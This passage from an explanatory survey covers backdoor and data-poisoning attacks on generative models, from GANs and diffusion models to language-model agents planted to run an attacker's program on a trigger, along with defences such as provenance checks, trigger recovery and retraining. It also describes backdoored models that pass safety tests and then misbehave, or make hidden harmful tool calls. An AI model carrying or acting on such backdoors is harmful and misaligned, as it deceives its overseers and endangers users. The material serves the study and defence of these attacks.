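In the test on celebrity faces, the second dataset contained only women. On ordinary codes, the backdoored GAN had an FID of 5.5, about 2% better than a clean GAN's, so measuring FID did not reveal the backdoor.

Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, needed neither a discriminator nor the training data. They took a finished generator $G$ and retrained or enlarged a copy, $G^*$, to minimise

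$$\mathbb{E}_z\|G^*(z)-G(z)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|G^*(z^*)-x^*\|^2$$

The first term keeps ordinary outputs the same, and the second makes the trigger code $z^*$ produce the target picture $x^*$. The researchers planted a picture of a stop sign in StyleGAN, a face generator, in less than a day on one graphics chip. Training StyleGAN had taken more than 41 days on the same kind of chip. Pixel values in ordinary outputs changed by just over 2% on average.

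Simply adding target pictures to a GAN's training data works badly. The training program draws the codes at random, so the attacker can't tie a picture to a particular code, and the target pictures turn up among the ordinary outputs. Rawat and colleagues found that at least 10% of the data had to be target pictures before the generator reproduced them reasonably well. At that level, the attack was easy to notice and training was unstable.

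### A mark on an autoencoder's input

An autoencoder takes an image as input, so the trigger can be a visible mark. Salem and colleagues trained one to reproduce ordinary images, but in some batches they added a coloured square to each input and compared the output with a target picture instead of the original. In one version, the autoencoder returned a negative of any face photograph that contained the square. Its squared error on unmarked photographs was 0.0031, only 0.0004 higher than a clean autoencoder's.

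This differs from the small pixel changes that can fool an ordinary encoder, because the attacker plants the weakness during training and doesn't have to search for one. Salem and colleagues warn that such a backdoor could defeat fraud detection. Some detectors flag records that an autoencoder reconstructs badly, and a backdoor could let marked records through.

### A second noising process in a diffusion model

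Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, introduced BadDiffusion, which puts the mark in the starting noise. During training, clean pictures go through the ordinary noising process. Poisoned examples go through an altered one, in which the target picture $x^*$ fades into noise that contains a mark $\delta$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^* + \left(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\right)\delta + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

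Suppose a pixel has the value 2 in the target picture and 1 in the mark. At a signal share of 0.64, the noisy value is $0.8\times 2 + 0.2\times 1 = 1.8$ on average, compared with 1.6 in the ordinary process. By the last step, the noise is centred on 1 instead of 0. The network learns to reverse both processes, so it turns marked noise into the target while still turning ordinary noise into an ordinary picture.

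Ordinary noise almost never sets off the backdoor. For example, if the mark shifts 100 of the starting numbers by 1 each, the marked noise is centred 10 standard deviations from ordinary noise.

Later attacks follow the same plan. *PureDiffusion* (2024) expresses them all in one general form, where they differ only in how much of the mark and how much noise each step adds. It reports that attackers typically poison 5% to 20% of the training data. According to *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), follow-up work such as TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion extended the threat to more kinds of target and to text-to-image models, and unified the methods.

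Chou and colleagues also showed that an attacker can plant the backdoor with little compute by fine-tuning a clean model. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, point out that open model-sharing platforms make the backdoored model easy to spread.

### The 250-document study

In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase. The phrase and the response are both text, so ordinary next-token training on documents that contain both is enough to link them. The attacker doesn't need access to the training program.

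Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They aimed to plant a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

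The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

During fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

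The study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a current commercial model do something dangerous. The largest model had 13 billion weights, and producing gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour to plant. Anthropic says that more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, were harder to plant in earlier work. The pretrained models didn't go through the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The count also includes only documents that reached the training set, and Anthropic describes getting them there as the attacker's main difficulty.

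### Harmful actions that survive later training

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens to plant a harmful behaviour, downloading and running an attacker's program. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The table gives the share of prompts on which the models downloaded and ran the program in at least one of 32 attempts.

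| Weights | Trigger: an ordinary-looking file path | Trigger: a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file path contained a company's name, so a request from someone at that company could be enough to trigger the backdoor. The rare string has to reach the agent some other way, for instance through a web page, as in prompt injection.

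At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250-document study. The largest model still ran the program on some prompts when the share was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in that study. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters for this behaviour.

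An attacker may be able to poison even 0.1% of the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that enters a training set. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical collection of training text.

### Masked diffusion language models

Cao and colleagues applied the idea of a second noising process to text. Their method, ShadowMask, replaces a share $\rho$ of the usual masks in poisoned examples with a trigger token. At a masking rate of 0.3 and a $\rho$ of 0.5, a 1,000-token text would keep about 700 tokens, with about 150 positions holding masks and another 150 holding triggers. The network learns to turn both back into the attacker's text.

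In small models trained from scratch, the backdoor worked almost every time when 0.1% of the examples were poisoned. It worked every time in LLaDA-8B, a larger model fine-tuned to answer questions. The share of good answers to ordinary questions fell only from 85% to 82%.

With 1% of examples poisoned, ordinary data poisoning produced a 36-token target 53% of the time, compared with 95% for ShadowMask. This suggests that masked models are harder to backdoor for someone who controls only the data. But Cao and colleagues designed the data-poisoning attack themselves, because no earlier attack of this kind existed for comparison, and someone may find a stronger one.

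### Poisoning without a trigger

Some poisoning changes what ordinary users get. *Nightshade* (2023) lets artists alter their pictures so that a text-to-image model trained on them learns the wrong meaning for a word. Unlike a cloak, it is meant to damage the model for everyone who uses that word. The paper presents it as a way to push developers into negotiating licences for training data.

Such an attack can work with few pictures because it concentrates on one word. Suppose a dataset has a billion pictures, of which 10,000 show a particular kind of object. If 1,000 poisoned pictures of it were added, they would make up only 0.0001% of the dataset but about 9% of the pictures with that caption. A developer can look for this damage by generating images for many common words and comparing them with an earlier model's. Rare words are easier to poison, and such a test is more likely to leave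 them out.

Poisoned text can also shift a language model's preferences. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) seeded public discussions with comments favouring one of two named entities. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, a 65-million-weight model preferred the favoured entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on instructions left about 40% of that shift, and less than 15% of the shift in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights.

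Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping more of the backdoor. One possible reason is that fine-tuning examples often affect general preferences, while clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it.

### Generated data that carries a backdoor

Developers who have few real pictures often add generated ones to train a classifier. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that generated pictures can carry a backdoor into the classifier. The attacker controls the generation process and makes a small, fixed change to the latent code partway through denoising. The pictures look normal and have correct labels, but a classifier trained on them learns to link the change with one class.

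The classifiers assigned new images with the same change to the attacker's class 72% of the time on average across six small datasets. The rate ranged from 40% on a set with 196 kinds of car to 98% on a version of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. The attacker had poisoned 20% of the pictures in the target class, which is plausible for someone who supplies the generated data but not for someone who adds a few pictures to a large collection.

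Twenty people tried to find the one poisoned picture in each group of five by eye, and they were wrong 80% of the time, the same as if they had guessed. DataElixir, a program that uses a diffusion model to clean suspicious pictures, lowered the attack's success rate from 98% to 78% on CIFAR-10 and from 72% to 51% on ImageNet.

### Checking where a model or dataset came from

The recipient of a model or dataset should first find out who made it, what they made it from, and whether the file is the one they published. A checksum, a short fingerprint of a file, shows whether anyone has altered the file since its release, but not whether the supplier was honest or the original training data was clean.

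Reading samples of the data finds only careless or large-scale poisoning. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest run would have had 250 poisoned documents among about 155 million. An inspector who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Automatic filters can examine all the data and easily remove gibberish, but Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary-looking prose with no special format to detect. Anthropic nevertheless argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because they can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has acted.

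### Inspecting outputs and weights

Rawat and colleagues tested two ways of finding a planted picture in a GAN trained on handwritten digits. They generated a million images and looked for the closest match, and they also searched for a code that produces the picture, as in latent inversion. The table gives the squared distance between the planted picture and the closest image found.

| Generator | A million random images | Search for a code |
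|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,820 | 821 |
| Backdoor in retrained weights | 1,814 | 0.002 |
| Backdoor in added weights | 1,814 | 816 |

Random generation missed both backdoors. The search found one, but it required knowing what the planted picture looked like. It missed the other, probably because the gradients vanished.

In that case, the backdoor was visible in the weights, because the added weights formed separate blocks with zeros between them. In the backdoored StyleGAN, however, the weights looked normal. Access to the weights is still essential, because a supplier who only hosts a model could send trigger codes to a second generator. This would be obvious from the model's structure but practically impossible to find from its outputs.

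For language models, standard tests are just as uninformative. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one 58.3%. The poisoned models never produced the harmful command on a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that the trigger can be an innocent part of the context, such as the current year, so a model can pass a safety test one year and misbehave the next. *SilentCall* (2026) describes agents that give the same visible answer with or without the trigger, but make a hidden, harmful tool call when it is present. A tester should therefore check the log of actions as well as the answers.

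A model's internal values can also help detect triggered prompts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It broke their internal values into separate features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the response, so switching them off may not disable the backdoor. The study also started with known triggers, whereas an auditor usually doesn't know the trigger.

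### Recovering the trigger

An auditor can also search for the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse, a widely used method for classifiers, looks for a pattern that pushes images into one class and raises an alarm if one class stands out. It raised no alarm for Xiang and colleagues' classifiers on any of the three datasets they tried.

For diffusion models, *Responsible Diffusion* describes defences that first recover the trigger and then use it to remove the backdoor. According to Cao and colleagues, one of these, Elijah, looks for shifts in the distribution during denoising and needs no real clean images.

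For language models, the search for a trigger has no obvious limits. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger is a set of short strings spread over a conversation, or even the act of fine-tuning the model. Removing suspicious text from the input doesn't help much, because nobody knows what to remove. When Cao and colleagues had prompts reworded before LLaDA-8B answered them, the backdoor still worked 95% of the time, while the share of good answers fell from 83% to 66%.

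Sometimes an auditor doesn't need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted one also set off harmful responses, but Souly and colleagues found that similar-looking phrases rarely set off their backdoor. So how close a guess must be seems to depend on how the attacker trained the backdoor.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can help auditors search for a trigger even when phrases close to it don't set it off. In a model with a backdoor tied to a deployment marker, the method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them activated the backdoor. The ranking gives an auditor a place to look but doesn't confirm that a backdoor exists.

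### Retraining

The last option is to train the backdoor away without finding it. Rawat and colleagues recommend continuing to train a suspect generator on its own normal outputs, in the hope that this removes the backdoor. It is also possible to train a new model to reproduce only the old one's normal behaviour, but this takes more work.

Further training on clean data has had mixed results against backdoors in language models. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Hu and colleagues used only clean data in three later stages of training, but in their largest model the file-path trigger still worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

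Without knowing the trigger, the recipient can't check whether retraining has worked. They can partly test the method by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and seeing whether the same retraining removes it. If the backdoor survives, the method is too weak, but even if it disappears, a backdoor planted in another way could still remain. Limiting an agent's permissions is therefore still worthwhile, as it is with prompt injection.
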